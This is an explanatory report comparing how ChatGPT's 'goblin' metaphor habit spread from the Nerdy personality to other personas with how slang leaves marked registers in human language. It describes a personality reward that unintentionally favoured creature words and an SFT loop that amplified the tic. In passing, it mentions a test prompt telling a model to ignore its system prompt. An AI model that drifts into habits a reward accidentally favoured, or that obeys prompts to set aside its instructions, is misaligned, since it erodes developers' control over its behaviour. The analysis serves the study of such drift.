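# How New Behaviours Spread Across Registers, Personas and Contexts Inside One Language Model

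## Registers, personas and what the comparison claims

A language model can pick up a habit while playing one character and then show it in others. OpenAI unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and gremlins when it trained ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the creatures also appeared in answers generated without that personality. Linguists know a similar pattern from human speech. New words and phrases often start in a special way of talking, such as professional jargon or banter among friends, and some pass into general use. Comparing the two patterns requires terms from both fields, starting with those that explain how one model comes to have several characters.

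### One set of weights, many personas

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads, and each error shifts the weights slightly. Predicting what people write requires some representation of those people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. A model can only continue the story plausibly if it tracks what each of them knows and wants. A persona is a consistent character that a model portrays through such predictions.

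A pretrained model has no settled character until developers give it one in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, called rollouts, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgements of answers. Post-training produces the default persona, the assistant character that the model shows when no instruction sets another.

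*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines where this default sits among the other characters a model can play. The researchers prompted three open models to take on 275 roles, from editor to oracle, asked each role 240 questions, and averaged the model's internal activity over the answers. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model. The largest dimension ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to consultants and reviewers, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Only one of the models had a pretrained version available, and when the researchers fed the same answers to that version, they found nearly identical dimensions. Post-training therefore seems to place the assistant among characters that the model already learned to represent in pretraining, and Lu and colleagues judge that it ties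 the model to that position only loosely.

Developers can also set a persona without changing the weights, by placing a system prompt before the user's message. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes the probability of an answer *y* as π_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *x* is the user's question, *c* the system prompt and θ the weights. The persona is a pattern in *y*, and *c* is one way to elicit it. The distinction matters because leakage occurs when the pattern appears in *y* although nothing in *c* calls for it.

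Commercial products mix the two methods. The ChatGPT personalities in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* are Default, Friendly, Quirky, Nerdy, Efficient and Professional. For Nerdy, OpenAI wrote a system prompt describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and also used a separate reward signal to encourage the style during reinforcement learning. Unlike swapping system prompts, training under one changes θ. All of the model's personas share θ, so a habit can spread from one to another.

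### Register, variant, innovation, propagation

A register is a way of using language that belongs to a kind of situation. A cardiologist who says "myocardial infarction" at a case conference and "heart attack" at the bedside has switched registers. A dialect belongs to the speaker's background instead. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of British speakers saying "boot" for the part of a car that Americans call the trunk. Register and dialect vary independently. Wolfram and Schilling (2015) describe a young woman from Northern California who may sound like a serious student, a flirtatious date or a caring daughter as the occasion changes, while her region of origin stays the same.

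A marked register stands out from ordinary use and signals something about the speaker or the occasion. Examples include legal drafting, with words like "hereinafter", and the sing-song voice adults use with babies. For a chat assistant, whose ordinary tone is plain and helpful, a nerdy or poetic manner is marked.

A variant is one of several ways of saying or doing the same thing. Blythe (2015), in *Symmetry and Universality in Language Change*, gives the example of chesterfield, sofa and couch, Canadian words for the same piece of furniture. Models have variants too. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, shows answers from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning toward different personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring, casual and poetic versions all decline to help, each in its own style.

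Linguists measure a variant's share. Blythe and Croft (2021), in *How individuals change language*, define the frequency of a new form as the proportion of relevant contexts in which speakers use it. Relevant contexts are easy to count for furniture terms, since speakers choose one term or another each time they mention the object. They are much harder to count for creature metaphors, because nobody knows how many sentences without a goblin metaphor could have included one.

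An innovation is a new variant at its first appearance, and propagation is the growth of its share afterwards. In a survey of Canadians that Blythe cites, "couch" was a rare alternative to "chesterfield" among the oldest speakers but the dominant word among the youngest. Blythe and Croft point out that linguists almost never observe an innovation as it happens, and start studying a new form only when it is already spreading. Developers are better placed, at least in principle, because they can save a model's rollouts and search them later for the earliest case.

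Some linguists reject the distinction between innovation and spread. *Joint innovation*, an article on sound change and grammaticalization (the process by which an ordinary word becomes a grammatical marker, as "one" became "a"), finds it unjustified. The distinction is still useful for models. A developer who removes the reward that started a habit has dealt with the innovation, but the data for the next model may still contain thousands of examples of the habit.

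### What sociolinguists have already written about models

Grieve and colleagues argue that any language model is a model of a variety of language, whether or not its developers know which one. They define a variety as a population of texts picked out by who produced them, in what situation and in what period. Varieties nest inside one another. English contains spoken English, which contains conversation, which contains telephone conversation. Fine-tuning a general model on customer-service transcripts narrows it to a sub-variety, and prediction improves because a narrower variety has less variation. Grieve and colleagues regard the dialogue that ChatGPT produces as much less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation, and they count exchanges between people and machines among the new varieties that linguists will have to describe.

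Their position paper reviews earlier research and adds no experiment. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is a real gap for this report because a reward can favour outputs unlike anything a population of speakers has ever said, whereas a corpus represents people who once wrote that way. The account therefore describes well what a persona consists of but explains little about why a habit would move from one persona to another.

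Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, come closer to the model persona. They write that in sociolinguistics a persona is a social type that emerges from recurrent choices of expression, rather than a fixed identity behind the words. They tested this idea with language models playing customers. For eight customer types, among them an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, they specified how often the customer should hedge, ask questions, use filler words or write in capitals, and compared this with the usual descriptions by adjectives. With the adjectives, software that compares writing style could barely tell the personas apart. With specified rates, it did moderately well for all five customer-service agents in the test. Two of the Gemini models hardly responded to the change, and Konnelly and colleagues call the study a pilot. It still establishes that one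 can write down a persona as a set of countable variants, which is necessary for comparing their shares.

### The comparison

| Human language | Language model | Role in the spread of a habit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Persona | The setting a habit starts in, and those it may enter | Published in part (Grieve and colleagues; Konnelly and colleagues) |
| Speech community | Training process | What carries the habit from one setting to another | Inference |
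| Social value | Reward | What favours one variant over its rivals | Inference |
| Generation of speakers | Model release | The unit in which change accumulates | Inference |

Even linking register to persona requires an inference that neither paper makes. In people the two can vary separately, since a lawyer can be pompous or kind in the same legal register. In a model, one system prompt usually sets both the character and the situation, so it is reasonable to treat persona and register as equivalent. However, an experiment that varies the prompt cannot show whether a habit depends on the character or the situation.

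Blythe's mathematics indirectly supports the link between social value and reward. If speakers merely reproduce variants in proportion to what they hear, the expected share of each variant stays constant, and actual shares change only by chance. A steady rise requires an asymmetry, such as a preference for the variant or for the people who use it. Reward supplies such an asymmetry. But people value a form largely because of who uses it, whereas a reward model scores a whole answer, so a mention of a goblin can be rewarded because the sentence around it is charming.

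The match between a generation of speakers and a model release is the weakest of the four. It would fit a theory in which language changes because children learn it slightly wrong. Blythe and Croft tested such theories against the recorded history of words like "the" and "a" in 52 languages and found very little support for them; theories that let people adjust their usage throughout life did better. A released model's weights, by contrast, stay fixed until the developer trains it again, so all lasting change happens between releases.

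Speakers in a speech community hear one another, but a model's personas hear nothing during training, when an algorithm adjusts a single set of weights. Whether the comparison between a model and a speech community still holds depends on what one takes a model to be.

### One speaker or a community of speakers

Grieve and colleagues treat an individual's language as the narrowest kind of dialect. If a model is one speaker with many styles, it has one such dialect, and its personas are registers of it. Training that strengthens a habit would then make it available in every persona, without it having to spread from one to another, and the demands of each register would only determine how often it appears. The habit's rates in different personas should therefore rise together during the same training, and one rate should give a fair guess at the others. A strict version of this prediction is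 the constant rate effect, the finding that a change advances at the same speed, in log-odds, in contexts where it is used to different degrees.

Now suppose a model is a community. There is something to this as well, given that millions of people wrote the pretraining text. In Blythe and Croft's model each speaker *n* uses the new form at a rate *x*ₙ between 0 and 1, and the community's rate is the average of these. After contact with another speaker *m*, the new rate is

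*x*ₙ′ = (1 − ε)*x*ₙ + ε*x*ₘ

where ε is the fraction of the old habit that gives way. With ε at 0.1, a speaker who has never used a form and meets one who uses it 40% of the time moves to 4%. Put personas in the place of speakers and the predictions change. The default persona should lag behind the one where the habit began. Personas with no contact should stay clean, and cutting the contact should stop the spread even while the original persona carries on.

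Personas do come into contact in one way, when developers reuse answers that a model generated under one persona as training examples for general use. Developers sometimes do this between rounds of training, and OpenAI names it as part of the loop that sustained its goblins. Personas have no such contact within a single round of reinforcement learning, so the community reading predicts no leakage there.

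Several results support the single-speaker view. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one topic and measured the same trait on other topics. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rates on the trained topic and on other topics were linearly related, and roughly the same line fit different models. Flattery appeared about as often on the new topics as on the trained one. The study compared topics, though, not personas under different prompts, and the line predicted models left out of the fit much less well for unsafe advice than for flattery.

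Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is tossing a coin to choose the model's task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a program to poison a city's water. When completing the user's sentence, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many such messages, the pretrained model underneath it typically stayed near even odds. The assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues consider one possible explanation, "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits grow stronger across everything the model writes, but they do not think the result settles the matter.

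Their own theory, the persona selection model, fits neither reading exactly. As *The Persona Selection Model* states it formally, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each training example of a question *x* and an answer *y* then counts as evidence. For a hypothesis *h* about the assistant's character, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

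P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) · P(*h*)

As an invented example, suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a sober assistant and 10% to a whimsical one, and that the sober assistant would use a creature metaphor 1% of the time and the whimsical one 20%. Training on a single such metaphor would raise the probability of the whimsical assistant from 10% to 69%, though real training moves in far smaller steps. If the prompt had asked for creatures, both assistants would have supplied them, and the metaphor would not have been evidence of character. Training still produces a distribution over assistants, which the conversation narrows further, and Marks and colleagues explicitly decline to assert one coherent assistant across all contexts. The theory therefore predicts spread, as the one-speaker reading does, but makes its extent depend on what the habit implies about whoever has it.

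It also makes goblin counts harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If the model is trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might turn Alice into a liar, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The answers would look the same. Similarly, a goblin under the default prompt could mean that the default persona has acquired the habit, or that the model has briefly switched to the nerdy one. In the second case, other nerdy traits should appear alongside the goblin, which one could check.

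Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a structure between one speaker and many, in which a shared default persona influences all the local personas on top of it. The effects of training spread when it reaches the shared persona, but stay mostly local when it changes only a local one. For a single training run, this looks like the best starting point, in effect treating the model as one speaker whose registers are separated to different degrees. The community reading fits better from one model to the next, where outputs pass from a persona that has a habit to one that does not. One could tell which reading fits a given case by tracking how often the habit appears with and without the original prompt during one run, before anyone reuses the outputs.

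## How a "goblin" habit spread from one ChatGPT personality

While one of its models was still in training, OpenAI counted creature words in answers with and without the Nerdy personality's prompt. This comparison can show whether a habit is confined to one personality or has spread beyond it. The count came late in an investigation that began in November 2025 and led to a public account on 29 April 2026. OpenAI had to explain why a chatbot started writing about goblins, why the habit grew under the Nerdy personality, and why it also grew in answers without it. The evidence is good for the growth under Nerdy, fairly good for the growth elsewhere, and thin for the origin of the word.

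### From complaints to one personality

The first clear sign of the habit came after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, although OpenAI thinks it may have started earlier. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming at the time. If a word is rare enough, its use can nearly triple without most users seeing it.

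GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later. OpenAI looked again and found that creature words were especially common in answers to users who had selected Nerdy. That personality's system prompt partly explains this, since it tells the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. But the published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures, and a model could follow it just as well with puns or jokes about physics.

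OpenAI also took the clustering as evidence against a broad internet trend, which it would have expected to spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This argument seems weak. If people online had started calling software faults goblins, a model would have learned the phrase together with the kind of person who uses it, and a prompt asking for a nerd would bring out both. The better evidence against a trend is what OpenAI later found in its training data and rewards.

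### How concentrated the mentions were

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To compare a Nerdy response with any other, one divides each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT. The figure of 26.7 is lower because it compares Nerdy with the average over all responses, which includes the Nerdy responses and is higher because of them.

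Neither number measures how common goblins were. The shares would be the same if Nerdy answers averaged eight mentions per ten responses and the others one per hundred, or if both rates were a thousand times lower. OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate of mentions per response for any personality, or the starting level for the 175% rise. It also doesn't say how many responses mentioned goblins at all, which could be far fewer than the number of mentions because one answer may use the word several times. Some of the 78-fold difference may come from what users asked. People who choose a nerdy mentor may well ask about fantasy games more often than people who choose a professional one, and an answer about Dungeons & Dragons can mention goblins because they are part of the game.

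Growth also differed by personality. A chart from OpenAI, whose figures PC Gamer reported, compares mentions under GPT-5.4 with those under GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient | Fell | Below 1 |
| Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

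These figures allow a rough estimate of the earlier gap, assuming that the 78-fold difference describes GPT-5.4, that the percentages compare rates per response, and that mentions outside Nerdy grew about as much as they did in Default. Under GPT-5.2, a Nerdy response would then have had about three times as many mentions as another response (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). A playful prompt alone might produce a threefold difference. Most of the concentration would therefore have arisen between the two releases, which suggests that training had a much larger effect than the prompt.

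OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblin mentions rose much faster under Quirky and Friendly than under Default, and they fell under the two most businesslike personalities. The habit seems to have spread most to the registers most like Nerdy's. Users' topics could also account for some of this pattern, and the chart doesn't show how much.

### What the reward explains

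OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying mentions of goblins, which had increased from release to release. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task holds the subject constant, so a question about fantasy games cannot distort the result. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored the answers containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

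OpenAI does not state how many datasets there were, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. With 21, creature answers would have scored higher in 16. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, creature answers would score higher in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The percentage also does not show how much higher creature answers scored. This is a more serious omission because reinforcement learning amplifies a habit faster when the reward for it is larger.

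It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or only the playful tone of the answers that contained them. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI describes no such test. The distinction makes little difference to explaining the growth under Nerdy, because training reinforces the word "goblin" along with the rest of the answer. It matters more for preventing similar habits, because a reward that favours whimsy in general could make another whimsical word more common after the goblins are removed.

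A reward can only strengthen what a model already produces now and then, so it cannot explain the first goblin. OpenAI's account begins with rewarded examples that happen to contain the word and goes no further back. Readers suggested origins in the comments on *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong that does not draw on OpenAI's explanation. One pointed to old hacker slang and quoted an early Unix manual in which a gnome collects the characters a user types. Another noted that technical writers used to blame mysterious faults on gremlins, and wondered whether a tester had mistaken this usage for a fixation. OpenAI's counts make that mistake unlikely, but the slang is a plausible source. Nobody seems to have traced the word to particular training texts.

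### Growth without the Nerdy prompt

The audit explained why mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy personality. To find out whether the style was transferring, OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. As the rate rose in samples with the prompt, it rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit probably came from training the Nerdy personality.

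This is better evidence than the production figures because both sets of samples come from the same stages of the same training. It is still not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI does not report training the same model without the Nerdy reward, a comparison that a laboratory replication can supply. Without that comparison, some other part of the training could have raised both rates together. The audit makes this less likely, since OpenAI compared reward signals and only one stood out, but a habit can also come from example answers, which a reward audit would not catch.

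In production, mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy and 1.6-fold under Default, which also fits awkwardly with the tracking. Unlike the tracking, the production chart compares two releases, with any other training that came between them, and covers whatever users happened to ask. OpenAI does not reconcile the two measurements.

The tracking also cannot show whether the default persona changed or the model briefly switched to the nerdy one, because OpenAI counted only creature words and reports nothing about other nerdy traits.

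OpenAI describes the wider spread as a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more frequent in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts as example answers for SFT.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

The audit supports the first two steps, and the tracking supports the third. For the fourth, OpenAI staff searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". They found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not say how many examples there were, what fraction of the data they made up, or which personality had produced them. The fifth step is the least certain because OpenAI reports no comparison between a model trained on those examples and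 one trained without them. It is therefore unknown how much of the spread came through reused answers and how much through the shared weights alone.

However it spread, the habit no longer depended on the original prompt by the time of GPT-5.5. That model never launched with a Nerdy personality, but its users still got more goblins and gremlins than users of GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also published an example, explained in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin. One clumsy drawing is very weak evidence that the habit had spread beyond words.

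An outside test, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, found little sign of the habit. It put several short questions to five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each, with no system prompt. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", it never chose "goblin", whereas GPT-5.2 chose it eight times out of ten. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two goblins in 50 answers. The author took this as evidence against an effect of reward training, which should have shown up here, and leaned slightly towards explaining the habit as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

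The test does not really bear on OpenAI's explanation, because the habit was to use goblins as metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Ten attempts are also too few to detect something rare. If 1% of answers contained a goblin, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. The results do suggest that the models had not acquired a general preference for the word. Instead, they increasingly used it as a metaphor when they had something suitable to describe, such as a bug or a stubborn file.

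### The remedies and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4. Mentions of goblins and gremlins then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Removing the Nerdy prompt could by itself account for most of such a drop, even with the model's weights unchanged. If former Nerdy users began to receive answers like everyone else's, total goblin mentions would fall by about 66%. Retiring the personality removed the setting where the habit was strongest, but the habit remained in the model.

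To address the cause, OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. The company gives no measurements from a model trained entirely after these changes, so its account doesn't show how well they work. A word filter that is too crude would discard legitimate answers about zoology and folklore, as the legitimate uses of "frog" suggest. A filter that listed only goblins and gremlins would have missed the raccoons.

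GPT-5.5 did not get the full benefit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they started testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature unless it is clearly relevant to the question. The instruction became public shortly before the explanation did. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* recounts that OpenAI had posted the prompt on GitHub earlier the same week, when it released the source code of Codex's command-line version. Ars Technica, quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), noted that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions.

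The same instructions may also have encouraged the style they were meant to restrain. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes a line saying that the tone of the model's final answer "must match your personality". OpenAI also calls Codex "quite nerdy". Mentions of goblins in Codex are therefore weaker evidence of leakage than mentions in ordinary chat, because a coding tool may produce a nerdy character without any prompt that names one.

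It is hard to judge how well the ban worked. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with every line mentioning goblins removed from its instructions, so anyone can compare the two versions, but it published no comparison itself. The small LessWrong test of the Codex prompt had mixed results. With the prompt, "goblin" disappeared from the favourite-word answers of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.4 named a goblin in three of ten answers to the question about creatures, after naming none without the prompt. This may be because that question told the model to ignore its system prompt. Strangely, when asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it, even though the prompt bans them.

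The ban applied to Codex, and ordinary users kept seeing goblins in ChatGPT's replies. In early May a writer at TidBITS listed eight goblin phrases from a long conversation about a presentation, including a file-format goblin "wearing a necktie". The eight phrases are not independent cases, because one refers back to an earlier goblin and a model that has used an image once is more likely to use it again. The writer added "don't mention goblins" to ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to all of a user's conversations.

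### Other habits that users and testers noticed in 2026

Later reports describe verbal habits similar to the goblin one but do not establish that they spread the same way. *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, June 2026) describes a Cornell University study of about 20,000 stories by models including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Words from a list of 11, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the names Elias, Elara and Mara, appeared in 88% of the stories. The researchers suspect a connection with safety and alignment training. Since models from three companies share the habit, a reward for one company's personality is an unlikely source. Common training texts, similar training methods or models learning from one another's output would explain the habit better.

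Swearing looks more like a change of personality. In August, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described a casual chat about a television series in which ChatGPT used the f-word before the user did. Colleagues of the writer and people in two Reddit threads had noticed the same thing. But the writer had already said "God damn" in that conversation, so the register was informal, and a model that matches its user's tone might swear there even if no habit had spread from another context.

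In a November report by Vals, a company that tests AI models, Connor Frank concluded that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves", according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*. If so, swearing depends on the situation, and harder tasks would produce more of it under any personality. To show that such a habit had spread from one personality, a developer would need to measure how often it appeared under each personality on the same tasks, and to find a reward or a set of examples that favoured it in only one.

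## How a new form leaves a marked register in human language

The goblin habit began under one personality's prompt and continued after that personality was gone. Words and phrases spread between groups of people in a similar way, which linguists describe in steps. A form begins in a marked register and comes to signal membership in the group that uses it. Outsiders adopt it, the signal fades, and eventually anyone can use the form without seeming to belong to the original group. Linguists can document fairly well where a form started and where it ended up, but why outsiders adopt it is much harder to observe.

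### Words that leave a small group

In the early twentieth century the French linguist Antoine Meillet explained many changes in vocabulary by the movement of words between social groups. On his account, groups such as soldiers, merchants and priests borrow words first, and the words then pass into the common language. A word's meaning tends to narrow when a small group adopts it and to broaden when it passes into general use. Groups also need a steady supply of new words, because frequent use weakens a word's force.

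The French word "vilain" once meant someone who lived on a farm. According to *Changements de sens*, aristocratic and bourgeois circles began using it for commoners in general, and then for anyone unpleasant, dishonest or wicked. Those senses have since passed into ordinary French. The word still carries the aristocrats' contempt, but using it no longer makes anyone sound like an aristocrat. Other new senses never leave the special language where they arose.

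English has taken in slang the same way. In an essay on slang, the linguistic anthropologist Asif Agha points out that "phone", "bike", "pub" and "bus" began as slang contractions and are now standard words. Nothing in their form explains why they became standard. He argues that a list of words is not enough to identify slang, because one also has to know who judges the words improper and in which period.

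### How a form comes to signal its users

People have to recognise a way of speaking as distinct before it can signal anything. Agha (2012), in *The social life of cultural value*, uses the term enregisterment for the processes by which a set of forms becomes recognisable within a language as a register. His main case is Received Pronunciation, the prestigious British accent.

A form that points to a group without naming it is an index of that group. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English online, sets out how such an index develops:

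1. A form correlates with a trait such as region or class.
2. Speakers notice the correlation, attach a value to the form and adjust their own speech accordingly.
3. The wider community comes to associate a whole set of such forms with one recognisable identity.

The value people attach to a form is separate from what the form refers to. *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2010) gives the example of "addy", which competed with "address" in an online hip-hop group. Both words refer to the same thing, so choosing "addy" mainly shows something about the writer. Online groups may rely especially heavily on slang to show this, because they have no identity outside their messages.

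### "Lady pond" on Twitter

Squires (2014), in *From TV Personality to Fans and Beyond*, analysed in detail how people on Twitter used the phrase "lady pond", a euphemism for women as objects of desire. A personality on the cable network Bravo made the phrase popular, and Bravo fans repeated it. It then spread to people who gave no sign of knowing where it came from.

Twitter users kept the phrase's form and meaning from Bravo and worked it into their own ways of writing, but the phrase lost its association with the network. Fans could presumably use it to signal to each other that they watched the same programmes. For later users, it was only a joking way to talk about attraction to women. Squires calls this loss of association indexical bleaching.

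She argues that bleaching both results from the phrase's spread and causes it to spread further. When someone uses "lady pond" in a tweet unrelated to television, readers can learn the phrase without learning its source. They can then use it without watching Bravo or wanting to resemble people who do, and their tweets spread it to others like them.

It is easier to show that spread causes bleaching than that bleaching causes further spread. The phrase can appear in tweets without any reference to Bravo, although the writer may still know the source. Showing that bleaching helped the phrase spread would require a comparison, for instance with an equally funny phrase that stayed tied to its programme. "Lady pond" may have spread simply because people liked it, and any phrase that spreads far enough will reach people who have never heard of its source.

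A form can also exchange one association for another. The Conversation's *They're serving what?* describes a 2019 study of tweets by gay British men, who used features of African American English such as "y'all mad at hunty". The study concluded that the men mostly wanted to sound sassy rather than to claim to be Black. Their borrowing relied on a stereotype of Black women, so the new association still depended on the old one. Many people who now use such features seem unaware of this history, yet the features may still make them sound sassy. "Bae" moved further from its original association. Its main users were African Americans until around 2014. The Walrus' *Don't Blame the Internet for New Slang* recounts how white people then began tweeting it and brands soon followed. A brand that writes "bae" presumably wants to sound young, so the word still has a social meaning, though a different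 one. Before calling a form bleached, one therefore has to check whether it has become neutral or acquired a new social meaning.

### Which new words last

A word can become more frequent without spreading beyond the group that first used it, because the original members may simply use it more. *Social Networks of Lexical Innovation*, a study of new words on Twitter, notes that most earlier research on new words measured only frequency, although theories of diffusion treat spread to new speakers and communities as the key feature of diffusion. A word can also spread to new kinds of sentence. In *Making "fetch" happen*, Stewart and Eisenstein (2017) compared this kind of spread with spread to new speakers and communities as predictors of a word's future use.

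They used about 1.6 billion public Reddit comments posted between June 2013 and May 2016. One of them went through the words whose frequency rose most steadily and picked out by hand 1,120 that were neither names nor words that might appear in a newspaper, including "lmao" and "tbh". For comparison, they found 530 nonstandard words that had risen in frequency and then declined, including "rekd" and "wot".

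Their measure of social dissemination came from Altmann and colleagues' work. It compares the number of people who used a word in a given month, *U*, with the number one would expect if everyone used it at the same rate:

*D* = log(*U* / *Ũ*), where *Ũ* = Σᵤ (1 − e^(−*f·m*ᵤ))

Here *f* is the word's share of all words written that month and *m*ᵤ is the number of words that user *u* wrote. Suppose that 1,000 people each write 1,000 words and that one word in a thousand is "addy". If everyone were equally likely to use it, about 632 people would write it at least once. If only 158 do, *D* is −1.39 (using natural logarithms), and "addy" is a niche word. Stewart and Eisenstein also calculated this measure for discussion threads and for subreddits (Reddit's communities).

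To measure linguistic dissemination, Stewart and Eisenstein counted the different three-word sequences in which each word appeared. In "that's cool af haha", for example, "af" appears in three. Frequent words appear in more sequences, so the researchers worked out how many a word of a given frequency usually has and measured how far each word was above or below that number.

Linguistic dissemination was the better predictor in all four analyses. In one, they held frequency and the social measures constant and estimated the probability that a word was growing, with 50% as the chance level. The estimate was below 40% for words in the lowest tenth of linguistic dissemination and nearly 70% for those in the highest. Spread across subreddits had a weaker effect, with an estimate of about 60% for words in its highest tenth. In another analysis, each additional unit of linguistic dissemination in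 a word's first three months was associated with a 28% lower risk of the word starting to decline, and none of the social measures had a statistically significant effect. "Kinda" grew and "sorta" declined, although they mean much the same thing. Early on, "kinda" had about five times the linguistic dissemination of "sorta", relative to frequency.

These results do not make a word's future easy to predict. Over two years, linguistic dissemination accounted for only 1.29% of the variation in how much the growing words' frequency changed. That is over three times as much as any social measure, but starting frequency accounted for 21.4%. Stewart and Eisenstein describe one of their analyses as causal, which is a strong claim to make from observational data. A useful word may both fit many sentences and attract new users, and its usefulness would then explain part of the result. Reddit data may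 also understate the effect of social factors, as they acknowledge, because many users stay within a few communities. Even the declining words had caught on to some extent, so the study cannot explain why most new words never do. It also did not cover phrases like "lady pond".

### What holds a form back

Disapproval is an obvious barrier to the spread of slang. Agha writes that slang exists at a value boundary, meaning that at least one group looks down on it and at least one other approves of it. Schools and dictionaries keep the disapproval going, which can discourage outsiders from using the slang. But disapproval can also make the slang more attractive to insiders, and so keep it alive among them, because using it sets them apart from the parents and teachers who complain. Insiders restrict its use too, since someone who knows a slang also knows when not to speak it.

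A form may also serve a purpose that exists only in one register. Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *From sunblock to softblock*, compared new words in American books, magazines and newspapers with new words in about 260 million English tweets. They tested two possible reasons for a new word to appear: few existing words have similar meanings, or interest in the topic is growing. They matched new words with older ones of similar frequency, length and meaning, such as "e-mail" with "message", and compared the words close to each in meaning. They found support for both reasons in both settings, but growing interest may matter less on Twitter.

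Ryskina and colleagues suspect that published writing and Twitter favour different ways of forming words. Their examples make this plausible. "Sunblock" and "e-mail", from published writing, name new things, while "Bruhhhhh", from Twitter, conveys a tone of voice, which is useful in a casual message but hardly ever in a news report. The comparison also mixes register with period, because the published texts go back to the nineteenth century and the tweets only to 2007. New words are also slow to reach print, so a word that appears there has probably been in wide use for some time.

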